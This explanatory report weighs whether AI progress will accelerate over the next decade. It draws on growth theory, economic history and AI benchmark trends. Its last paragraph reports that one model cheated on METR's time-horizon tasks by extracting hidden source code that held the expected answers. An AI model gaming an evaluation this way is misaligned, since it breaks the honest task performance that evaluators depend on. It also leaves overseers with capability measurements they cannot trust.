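# Whether AI Innovation Will Accelerate over the Next Decade, and What Industry's Slow Adoption of Machine Learning Shows

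## The question and the two arguments

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise require human intelligence, such as reading a contract, recognising a face or writing a program. Most current systems use machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to a large body of examples instead of relying on rules that a developer writes by hand. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn this way from text.

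Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance over the next ten years. Proponents of one popular forecast argue that technological change has been exponential since the steam engine, so AI will advance faster and faster. Critics often reply that industry has yet to absorb the machine learning it already has, so progress will be slower than forecast. The two sides talk past each other more than they need to, because the forecast is about what laboratories will produce and the reply is mostly about what firms do with it. Both sides also use "innovation" and "exponential" so loosely that a person could accept most of what each side claims.

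### Innovation, adoption and diffusion

*AI innovation* here means the creation of new AI methods and more capable AI systems, not their use. *Adoption* is the decision by one firm or person to use a technology. *Diffusion* is the spread of the technology through an economy, and it has both breadth (how many use it) and depth (for how much of their work). Many people can use a technology for only a small share of their work. *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on his work with Sayash Kapoor, gives an early estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

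Jotwell, an online journal in which legal scholars review recent work, has a clear example of the whole sequence. A laboratory creates the next version of a language model. Someone uses the model to power a better legal research tool. Law firms then may or may not adopt the tool in large numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor take this three-part division from an established theory of how innovations spread and apply it to AI. In the theory's terms, the new model is an *invention*, the product is an *innovation*, and the take-up is *diffusion*. The slides use finer steps, in which language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, individuals who make simple apps with AI are the early adopters, and extreme personalisation is an example of the adaptation that comes last. In ordinary usage, "innovation" has a different meaning. The British magazine Prospect, writing about the same work,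 uses "innovations" for what happens in AI labs, as this report does. When Narayanan and Kapoor write about slow innovation, however, they mean products. Product-building is hard to categorise, and this report counts it as AI innovation only where it makes the system itself more capable.

The labels matter because part of the dispute comes from people forecasting different things. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) separate capability, deployment and societal transformation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, and attribute much of the apparent disagreement about its arrival to forecasters using different definitions or targets. These differences do not explain all of it, because people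 with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

Both sides use the term *general-purpose technology*, which means a technology that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions, as steam power and electricity did. *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers, describes AI as one of these technologies and compares it to electricity. People who expect acceleration use the comparison to place AI in a line that begins with the steam engine. Sceptics also use it, to ask how long firms took to make use of the earlier technologies.

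### Four kinds of growth

Suppose a measure of technology starts at 100 and gains 50 in the first period. Later gains depend on the kind of growth.

| Kind of growth | Start | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Growth in period 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 20% |
| Exponential | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 | 50% |
| Hyperbolic | 100 | 150 | 263 | 607 | 2,449 | 304% |
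| Logistic (ceiling of 500) | 100 | 150 | 216 | 292 | 368 | 26% |

*Linear* growth adds the same amount each period, so the percentage growth rate falls. *Exponential* growth adds the same percentage each period, so the doubling time stays the same. In *hyperbolic* growth, the percentage rises with the level. In the table, growth is 50% at a level of 100 and 75% at a level of 150. *Logistic* growth follows an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential and flattens towards a ceiling.

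*Acceleration*, in the strict sense, is a rising percentage growth rate, so that doubling times shorten. Only the hyperbolic row meets this definition. Larger absolute increases at each step are not enough, because even the logistic row has them for a while (50, then 66, then 77) before the ceiling makes them shrink.

The difference is easiest to see at an ordinary rate of growth. An economy that starts at 100 and grows by a constant 2% a year adds 2 in the first year. It doubles every 35 years (ln 2 / ln 1.02), so after 35 years it reaches 200 and adds 4 a year. After 140 years it reaches 1,600 and adds 32 a year, sixteen times what it added in the first. Someone alive then sees far more change in a year than their great-great-grandparents did, and may well describe it as "faster and faster", even though the economy still takes 35 years to double.

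If the growth rate instead starts at the same 2% but rises in proportion to the level, the level after *t* years is 100 / (1 − 0.02*t*). The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, and at year 50 the formula gives infinity. No real quantity can become infinite, so a hyperbolic trend must end at some point.

Logistic growth is a different problem for forecasters because they can't easily recognise it in time. After two periods the exponential and logistic rows of the table stand at 225 and 216, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide. An anonymous computational neuroscientist made this point in *Interview with cvgig* (2022), recorded eight months before the release of ChatGPT. The neuroscientist agreed that AI capabilities were growing exponentially, then added that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential". Vael Gates, then a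 postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, conducted the interview as part of a series in 2022. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) contains eleven interviews from the series, six with people who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and five with people Gates picked as especially useful to hear on safety.

On a chart with a logarithmic scale, exponential growth makes a straight line, hyperbolic growth bends upwards and logistic growth bends downwards. A pure exponential has no knee, because every stretch of it is a scaled-up copy of the stretch before. The bend it appears to have on a linear scale moves when someone rescales the axes. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil said in a March 2025 talk that "We're at the knee of the curve", according to *Ray Kurzweil*, a web collection of his recent statements. For there to be a real knee, the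 growth rate itself has to rise.

### The argument for acceleration

Laid out in steps, the argument is short:

1. Technological change has been exponential since the steam engine.
2. AI continues that record.
3. It is safe to extend the record ten years ahead.
4. So AI will advance faster and faster over the next ten years.

The opening premise is a claim about economic history that can only be checked against a chosen measure. Possible measures include output per person, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined, economists' usual proxy for technology) and the performance of particular machines. These may have grown differently.

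The claim that AI continues the record could be a forecast about the economy or about AI itself. As a forecast about the economy, it means that AI is the latest general-purpose technology and will keep growth at its old rate as the contribution of earlier ones fades. As a forecast about AI, it means that AI's own measures, such as computing power or test scores, will follow a curve of the same shape.

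Extrapolating from past growth assumes that whatever has driven it will continue. In *Interview with cvgig*, the interviewer, Gates, makes the case for extrapolation, starting with AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that set off the current wave of machine learning, and ending with GPT-3, a language model that could write, translate, code and do some mathematics. Gates says that if money and talent keep flowing in, nations and companies keep competing, and algorithms and hardware keep improving, the same approach "might very well scale to very general systems", or it might hit a ceiling. Later, Gates goes back 10,000 years, to a time when nothing much changed from one lifetime to the next.

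*AI Revolution*, a summary by the Indian technology company Infosys of a talk by a Professor Fergusson, contrasts the gradual evolution of the steam engine with the "explosive trajectory" of AI. According to the summary, earlier inventions reached plateaus of efficiency, while AI "compounds on itself", helped by computing power that has doubled every two years for over half a century. This is a vendor's publicity and carries no weight as evidence, but the argument is a common one. If AI breaks with the record of earlier inventions, that record can't support the forecast, which has to rest on AI's own trend.

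Whether the conclusion follows from the premises also depends on what "faster and faster" means. If it means larger steps each year, the conclusion follows, because any exponential growth produces them. If it means a rising growth rate, the premises are not enough, because an exponential that continues for ten more years keeps the same doubling time. The stronger conclusion requires showing either that past growth was hyperbolic all along or that something is about to raise the growth rate.

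The usual candidate for that something is AI that does AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes, without endorsing it, the expectation that progress should speed up dramatically once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, because the abilities of human experts would no longer limit it. The paper's wording also shows how easily the two ideas merge. It describes "exponentially compounding" progress, and then a gap between the leader and its rivals that grows at an "ever accelerating" pace. Exponential growth at a constant rate would already widen the gap by larger amounts each year, so the dramatic speed-up is an additional claim.

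David Duvenaud, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, gave an economic version of the argument in a February 2022 interview (Gates, 2022, *Interview with David Duvenaud*). He expected that in five or ten years expensive AI systems would be able to do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well. The incentive to cut the cost of running them would then be so strong that, after another five or ten years, "everything will change really quickly". He called these dates the single most likely outcome and thought that the real ones might well fall a decade or two later. In this account, user demand helps to drive down the cost of the systems, and the lower cost leads to many more of them.

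### The objection from slow adoption

The reply takes the demand side as its starting point and comes to the opposite conclusion.

1. Industry has yet to absorb the machine learning it already has.
2. Slow absorption is a reason to expect a slower pace.
3. So AI will advance more slowly than the forecast implies.

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known source for the factual claim. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on their work, reports that many applied systems still rely on decades-old statistical tools. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly states the inference that adoption, not innovation, determines the pace of technological change, and that economic, social and infrastructural factors hold adoption back.

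"Technological change" in that line could mean change in the laboratory, in the economy or in both. People who say that slow adoption implies slower AI mean at least five different things.

Some mean that sales fund research. Laboratories need chips, electricity and staff, and in the long run customers have to pay for them. If firms are slow to buy, revenue falls short, investors lose patience and research budgets shrink. The cuts could be delayed for years, since investors can cover the shortfall while they wait for sales. The researcher in *Interview with cvgig* thought commerce was already strongly influencing the science in 2022, and for the worse, because companies make large sums by slightly outperforming their competitors and so fund small gains in performance at the expense of understanding how the systems work.

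Others mean that developers learn from use, because they discover some of a system's faults only when people use it for real work, with messy inputs and consequences for mistakes. With fewer users in fewer settings, developers learn less, and a larger research budget won't necessarily make up for that. Narayanan relies on this link between use and progress in a longer argument, made with Kapoor, that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop.

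A third group is concerned with the economy and does not particularly dispute the forecast for the laboratory. They argue that however fast AI innovation is, output and employment will change gradually because firms adopt each advance at different times. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said something similar on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that technologies spread so slowly that "everything ends up being averaged up into the same exponential", and he expects the same of AI. He therefore accepts exponential growth but denies acceleration, which is consistent as long as the two terms are kept distinct.

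Slow adoption may also be evidence that AI systems are weaker than their makers claim. If the systems were as good as their test scores suggest, firms would hurry to buy them, and many firms don't. In his slides, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products, and warns that evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discuss AI tools that fail lawyers on real, non-trivial tasks. On this reading, slow adoption is a symptom of weak technology and does not itself slow progress. Government subsidies for buying AI systems would raise the adoption figures without making the systems better. The objection is directly about how much progress there has been so far, and only indirectly about the next ten years.

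On the remaining reading, slow adoption has left industry with a backlog of unused methods, and working through it would bring years of further change even if laboratories produced nothing new. The neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* took this view, and was sure that there were "hundreds of untapped ways to use" even basic AI, with too few people in the field to pursue them. The same neuroscientist warned about saturating curves and thought general AI was at least fifty years off. The backlog reading is hard to combine with the claim that the technology is weak, at least for any one method, since firms miss no opportunity by ignoring a tool that fails at their work. The further change would come from the spread of existing methods, so a person can accept this reading and still expect AI innovation to slow down.

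## Has technological change been exponential since the steam engine?

Kurzweil, the inventor who said in 2025 that we are at the knee of the curve, published the best-known version of the first premise in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling about every decade and had been increasing since the first living cells, long before the steam engine. He attributed this acceleration to feedback, in which each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, so the stages follow one another ever more quickly.

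He concluded from the ten-year doubling that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. If the first decade runs at twice that rate, it contributes 20 years' worth of progress. The second contributes 40, the third 80, and all ten decades together 20,460.

Despite the essay's title, this part of the claim describes ordinary exponential growth. If yearly progress doubles every ten years, the accumulated total soon doubles every ten years too, growing at a constant 7.2% a year. Kurzweil also claims that the rate of acceleration is itself rising. That would be acceleration in the strict sense, and his measured evidence for it comes mainly from computers.

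### Milestones and machines

For technology as a whole, Kurzweil relies on a list of milestones. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, and the major steps of the Cambrian explosion, when many animal body plans appeared, took tens of millions. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By AD 1000 a major shift took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine* gives a shorter version of this argument, in which the time between "salient events" keeps shrinking.

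People know the recent past in far more detail than the distant past, so they count more of its events as "salient". The World Wide Web has its own entry on Kurzweil's list, while tens of thousands of years of improvements to stone tools share one. This habit is enough to make change appear to speed up. Suppose someone picks the most important event from roughly a million years ago, then one from 100,000 years ago, then 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10. The gaps between events shrink tenfold at each step and appear to approach zero at the present day. In the same kind of list made in 1700, they would have appeared to approach zero in 1700.

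People did reach this conclusion at earlier dates. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating*, a commentary from a technology-policy think tank in Washington, quotes the futurist Alvin Toffler, who wrote in 1970 that the change under way was probably bigger than the industrial revolution. It also cites the historian Henry Adams, who saw an electric dynamo at the Paris exhibition of 1900 and felt that wholly new forces had broken his "historical neck". Nobody seriously thinks that the Stone Age changed as fast as the twentieth century, so the shrinking gaps between milestones are at least partly real. But a list of milestones can't measure the rate of change, let alone show whether it is exponential or hyperbolic.

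Kurzweil's computer data are better, because they have a unit. He plotted calculations per second per $1,000, at constant prices, for 49 well-known calculators and computers, from the mechanical devices of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of the 1990s. On a logarithmic scale the points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. The annual growth rate rose from 26% to 41% to 100%, which is acceleration by the strict definition.

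He also addressed the objection that exponentials turn into S-curves. He agreed that each way of building computers follows an S-curve, and predicted that transistors on flat chips would stop shrinking by 2019. But the industry had already moved from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and each time a new method took over as the old one flattened. This is a reasonable account of the past, but four transitions are a small sample from which to assume that a successor will always be ready in time.

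In Kurzweil's mathematical model, the acceleration comes entirely from another assumption, that total spending on computing grows exponentially. In the simple version, computing power per dollar is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, so growth is exponential at a constant rate. To reproduce the upward bend, Kurzweil adds the growth in spending and assumes that knowledge grows with spending multiplied by power per dollar. The growth rate then rises with spending, and if spending stops growing, the rate becomes constant again.

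Computing speed is also a narrow measure of technology. Econlib (2005), a post on the economics of accelerating growth, proposed testing the wider claim by whether output per person in 2025 would be more than five times its 2005 level. That would have required growth of about 8.4% a year. US output per person rose by less than 50% over that period.

### Steam's contribution to British growth

Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian at the London School of Economics, worked out what steam did for the economy that first used it. He used growth accounting, a method that divides the growth of output among its sources. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2003) counted two contributions from steam to the growth of output per worker. Workers had more steam power at their disposal, and steam power became cheaper to supply.

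In Crafts's figures for stationary engines, steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year between 1870 and 1910, and the engines earned about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of 0.09% a year. Over the same period, the annual cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, that saved £37.7 million a year by 1910, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, the saving adds 0.05% a year, for a total of 0.14%. Crafts did the same calculation for railways, and his estimates for the whole period are as follows.

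| Period | Stationary engines (% a year) | Railways (% a year) | All steam (% a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam added almost nothing to growth before 1830, sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, puts the peak of steam's contribution about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Early engines burned so much coal that they were too expensive to compete with water power in many trades. That changed only with high-pressure engines, which became practical for textile mills in the 1840s.

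The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as factories gathering in cities because steam freed them from rivers. Crafts argues that these benefits were negligible before 1850 and perhaps considerable afterwards, so including them would make the delay more pronounced. He also compares steam with information technology, which contributed 0.68% a year to US productivity growth as early as 1974–90, more than steam did at its height. He attributes only a modest part of the gap to statisticians' more generous allowance for quality improvements in computers.

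Although steam played a small role, Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, attributes the whole acceleration in British labour productivity to technological change, once he includes the new machines that embodied it. Total factor productivity in Britain did not grow between 1760 and 1780, then grew by 0.3% a year from 1780 to 1831 and by 0.75% a year from 1831 to 1899. Growth almost stopped in the years before the First World War, although Crafts warns that comparing the first and last years of a period exaggerates the drop.

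Britain's growth accelerated in the century after Watt, from zero to three-quarters of a percent a year, and then the rate levelled off. Economists who study general-purpose technologies expect roughly this pattern. A new technology has little effect at first, then raises growth for some decades, until its possibilities run out and the effect fades. Growth slows if the next such technology arrives late.

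### Income and productivity since 1870

After about 1870 the United States gradually overtook Britain as the most productive large economy, and its record is the best evidence that technological change has been exponential. US output per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for a century and a half, through the Depression, two world wars and several changes of leading technology. That steady rate supports calling the growth exponential, but not accelerating.

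Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a curve that bends upwards need not be exponential. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, fitted two curves to US output per person from 1890 to 2019, one exponential and the other quadratic (rising with the square of time). Both passed close to the data, but the quadratic was slightly closer. By the end of the period the exponential was off by about $8,000, or 13% of actual output per person, an error that looks tiny on the logarithmic scale textbooks use.

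Output per person also rises for reasons other than better technology, such as more machinery per worker. Total factor productivity leaves those out. Philippon finds that its growth fell from about 2% a year in the early 1950s to 0.5% after 2010, using a widely used series for American business that also adjusts for workers' education.

The economist Robert Gordon examines this slowdown in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that the inventions of the late nineteenth century, including electric light and power, the internal combustion engine and running water, changed almost every part of daily life at once, and that much of the change, such as freeing households from carrying water by hand, could happen only once. The benefits peaked between 1920 and 1970. In Gordon's account, total factor productivity has since grown at barely a third of its rate in those decades, apart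 from a short revival around 2000, because computers have mainly changed entertainment, communication and the handling of information.

Some economists reply that official statistics miss much of the value of free digital services. But the statistics also missed much of the value of electric light and antibiotics, so this explains a slowdown only if the error has grown. Gordon's argument is more convincing about the past than about the future. He finds that inventions since 1970 were narrower than earlier ones, but a technology able to do many kinds of intellectual work might be as broad as electricity. Still, on his evidence, the record since the steam engine includes one exceptional half-century, and forecasters who include it in their average will overestimate progress in an ordinary one.

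### Three curves through the long record

Philippon thinks the same slowdown in percentage growth is to be expected, because productivity was never exponential. In the standard model, the expected gain each year is a constant fraction of the current level, so *A*(*t*+1) = *A*(*t*) × (1 + *g*). In his additive model, the expected gain is a constant amount, so *A*(*t*+1) = *A*(*t*) + *b*. With US productivity in 1947 set to 1, he estimates that *b* is 0.0245 a year. Growth is then 2.45% in the first year, half that once productivity has doubled after about forty years, and close to 0.8% today.

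Either an exponential or a linear model can fit past data, so Philippon tests both on years not used to fit them. A straight line fitted to US data from 1947 to 1983 stays close to actual productivity through 2019, while an exponential fitted to the same data climbs far above it. Philippon then repeats the test for every year since 1900, refitting both models as data arrive. The exponential model's errors are 25–40% larger than the linear model's for the US, and 30–60% larger on average across 23 countries.

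Under additive growth, higher productivity makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital, which raises output further. Output per hour therefore still grows by a larger amount each year, even as its percentage growth falls towards zero. The additive and exponential models, neither of which has a rising percentage growth rate, give fairly similar forecasts over ten years. From today's level, the additive model adds about 8% to US productivity by 2036, and an exponential at the post-war average rate adds about 15%.

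The additive model has to be modified to fit the longer record, because a straight line drawn backwards from 1890 would put American productivity at zero around 1831. Philippon therefore allows the yearly gain to jump when a new general-purpose technology arrives. He finds jumps in Britain around 1650 and 1830 and in the US around 1930, when industry was finally using electricity on a large scale. For the early British data, he has to infer productivity from income per person, using assumptions he calls heroic. The yearly gain is larger after each jump, so productivity curves upwards over the four centuries, with nearly all of the curve coming from these three jumps.

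A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* summarises a critique that compared the linear and exponential models more evenly and found that exponentials do better over longer periods. According to the critique, the linear model fits recent data better mostly because of how Philippon models random errors. The standard exponential model also assumes that shocks grow with the level of productivity, but the data contradict this, since American productivity growth was much more erratic before the Second World War than after it. The exponential model may therefore do worse because of its assumption about shocks, even if its trend is right.

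In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) test the question more formally. They start with a 90% probability on the exponential model and 10% on the additive model, then update these according to how well each model forecasts US productivity ten years ahead. They let the trend in both models drift over time. The additive model's probability stays near 10% until about the 1970s, then rises close to 100% and stays there apart from a dip in the 2000s. The result holds under several changes to the set-up, and they also run a version in which the size of the shocks can change abruptly.

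The test has limits, most of which Jones and colleagues state. Data up to 1960 can't separate the models, so almost all the evidence comes from the last six decades. The result for China is ambiguous. The test rejects the strong upward curve of a true exponential, but not every weaker curve. A common way to express the range of possible curves is to let new ideas in each period depend on *A* raised to a power φ. A steady research effort then gives exponential growth if φ is 1 and a straight line if φ is 0. Jones and colleagues put φ near 0 for the economy as a whole. In a further 2026 version of the paper, they describe US growth more narrowly as "conditionally additive".

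The hyperbolic accounts, by contrast, describe growth that is faster than exponential, and they start much earlier. The best-known theory comes from Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everyone can benefit from an idea once someone has had it. For most of history, better technology produced more food, which increased the population rather than making people richer. The larger population then improved technology faster, which made the population grow faster still. The population's growth rate therefore rises with its size, as in the hyperbolic row of the earlier table. Kremer found that population did grow faster when it was larger over most of the last million years. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, and found that those that started with more people and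 land had more advanced technology by 1500.

Robin Hanson, in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), fitted similar data with three successive modes of exponential growth in world output, which were hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before, but the growth rate was constant within each mode. David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), went back to a smooth hyperbola, added random shocks, and fitted it to world output since 10,000 BC. His median projection reaches infinity in 2047, which he took as a sign that the model leaves something out rather than as a literal forecast.

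These curves depend heavily on educated guesses about world population and output thousands of years ago. Some researchers also fill gaps in income data by assuming the kind of relationship between population and income that others then test. Britain's series of income per person is unusually long, but the version Philippon uses has a single value for the year 1000 and annual figures only from 1252. It shows practically no growth until the 1600s. Flat income doesn't contradict Kremer, whose theory predicts more people at the same standard of living, but it means much of the visible acceleration in living standards comes from one episode. The data are so sparse that a smooth hyperbola, Hanson's steps and a single industrial take-off can all fit them.

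The recent record is much clearer. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%, because richer families chose to have fewer children and better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Output growth in the most advanced economies also stopped rising. Growth has therefore not been hyperbolic for the last fifty years, even if it was for the ten thousand years before. For hyperbolic growth to resume, something would have to substitute for the extra people, and the usual proposal is AI systems that do research.

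William Nordhaus looked for signs of such a restart in economic data. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asks whether rapid progress in computing could eventually make the whole economy grow faster and faster. In his model, this depends on how easily cheap computing can replace other inputs. If it can replace them easily enough, computing takes a growing share of the economy and overall growth approaches the rate of the fast-improving sector. If the other inputs remain necessary, they limit growth. The first case should produce signs well in advance, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to capital. Nordhaus found that capital's share had risen but productivity growth had not accelerated, and most of his tests came out against an approaching singularity. His data end before the current generation of AI, and his tests would not have detected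 a sudden change.

### Single technologies

The premise fits individual technologies much better than it fits economies. The standard example is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip-maker Intel. He observed in the 1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years, and the industry kept up roughly that pace for decades. This is extraordinarily fast exponential growth, about 41% a year, but the growth rate is constant rather than accelerating. ITIF argues that the pace has been slowing, and quotes Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang as saying that Moore's law "isn't possible anymore".

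Steam technology improved far more slowly than computing. Crafts reports that engines before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower, and the best engines of the early twentieth century about 2. That is just under four halvings in some 140 years, or about one every 35 years. Stationary engines improved fastest from 1850 to 1870, when their productivity grew by 3.5% a year, a doubling time of twenty years. Extending "the exponential since the steam engine" to computing therefore joins two curves whose doubling times differ by a factor of ten or more.

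Moore's law might be an exception, so a larger sample is useful. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer, Bui and colleagues, 2013) uses cost and production records for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. It fits several formulas to the data available in each past year and checks their forecasts against later costs. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles, forecast slightly better than the other formulas. A generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, did nearly as well. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, and then both give the same curve.

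This supports the premise, since exponential improvement is common well beyond electronics. But the percentages vary widely from one technology to another, so there is no single rate of technological change that AI could be expected to follow. The sample also includes only products that stayed on the market long enough to leave a record, which probably excludes many that improved for a while and then stalled. And cost is a narrow measure of progress. As ITIF points out, a computer that is twice as fast is worth somewhat more to its owner, but not twice as much.

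Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, offer a task-based explanation of how so many machines can improve exponentially while productivity growth in the economy slows. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), a preliminary draft whose numbers they expect to change, they estimate that in the American sectors they study, the productivity of capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and all general improvements combined. Most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. But production needs many tasks together, and those still done slowly limit total output. On this account, we should normally expect rapid progress in one technology alongside modest growth overall.

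### More researchers for the same rate

A steady curve also doesn't show how much effort kept it steady. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues, 2020) separates growth from effort with an identity in which the growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, defined as the percentage growth each researcher produces. If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, productivity must have fallen by the same factor.

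"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses computer chips as its leading example. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but according to the passage that ITIF quotes, each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in this sense fell by the same factor. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings, so the number of researchers needed doubled roughly every ten years. The paper also finds that research productivity fell in other areas, including crop yields and medicine, and that it has halved about every 13 years for the US economy as a whole.

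Philippon cites a reply by Alexey Guzey and colleagues, who dispute the conclusion that ideas have become harder to find. They point out that it follows only if a constant *percentage* gain counts as a constant amount of progress. Suppose one team doubles a chip from 1,000 transistors to 2,000, and decades later a team with 18 times as many researchers doubles another from one billion to two billion. The second team achieved one-eighteenth of the percentage growth per researcher but added over 50,000 times as many transistors per researcher, so research productivity rose on a linear measure. Philippon concludes that Moore's law, adjusted for research effort, is better than linear but worse than exponential.

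The reply answers pessimism about researchers, who may be as inventive as ever, but it doesn't support the forecast. A forecast of exponential progress measures progress in percentages, and by that measure the chip industry kept its pace only by hiring more people. Kurzweil's model likewise depends on a growing budget. The curve shows the progress that growing effort produced in the past, so anyone who extends it has to say where the next increase in effort will come from.

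### What survives of the premise

The answer depends on the measure and, for the economy, on the century.

| Measure | The record | Constant exponential? | Rising growth rate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British total factor productivity, 1760–1913 | From zero to 0.75% a year by the mid-nineteenth century, then level or lower | No | Only in the first hundred years |
| US output per person since 1870 | About 2% a year | Roughly | No |
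| US total factor productivity since 1947 | From about 2% a year to 0.5%, close to equal yearly amounts | No | No, falling |
| World output over millennia | Faster growth in later eras, from very uncertain data | No | Until the twentieth century |
| Transistors per chip | Doubled about every two years for decades | Yes, with many more researchers | No |
| Computing speed per dollar, 1910–2000 | Doubling time fell from three years to one | No, faster | Yes |

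Only two rows, world output and Kurzweil's computers, support "faster and faster" in the strict sense after 1900, and world output stops doing so by the second half of the century. The steam engine adds very little to the case, because neither the engine nor the economy around it improved at close to the rates that AI forecasters have in mind. If AI's own measures have grown at least as fast as computing did, the forecast can rest directly on those measures and on the spending and research effort that produced them.

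## Extending AI's trends ten years ahead

Two measures of AI progress cover enough years and enough systems to be worth extending by a decade. The Epoch Capabilities Index rates AI models on a common scale of ability, and the time horizon expresses their ability in hours of human work. Both began rising faster in 2024. It is much less clear whether they have sped up again since.

### The change of pace in 2024

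Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, builds the index from many benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed questions. The best models soon answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, so no single benchmark can show a trend over several years. The institute therefore estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A model gets a high rating if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. This puts models on one scale even if they have no benchmarks in common.

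Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that, which is about 90% faster. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, scores about 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, about 150. The pace has barely changed in the more than two years since the speedup. In September 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier, and its fit to the leading scores since September 2024 gave 14 points a year. The size of the speedup is uncertain because the slower period includes models from before 2023 whose scores are rough estimates.

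The time horizon comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve of success rate against task length, measured by how long the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model needs.

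From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days. When METR refitted the trend in January 2026, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. If growth had been steadily exponential, the starting date would have made little difference, so this is evidence that growth has been faster than exponential. But the 89-day figure rests on few models and is sensitive to the choice of tasks. METR's previous set of tasks gave 109 days for the same period. The new set lowered the estimated horizon of an early GPT-4 from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214, which makes the trend steeper even though neither model had changed.

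Later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in May 2026, using the stricter horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said "roughly every four months" in June. Going from seven months to four is a 75% speed-up, but Epoch AI estimates a speed-up of only 40% for the same measure, starting in October 2024.

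By then METR's tasks were almost too short to measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. In spring 2026 it estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was difficult to measure because it cheated, sometimes by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated such attempts.

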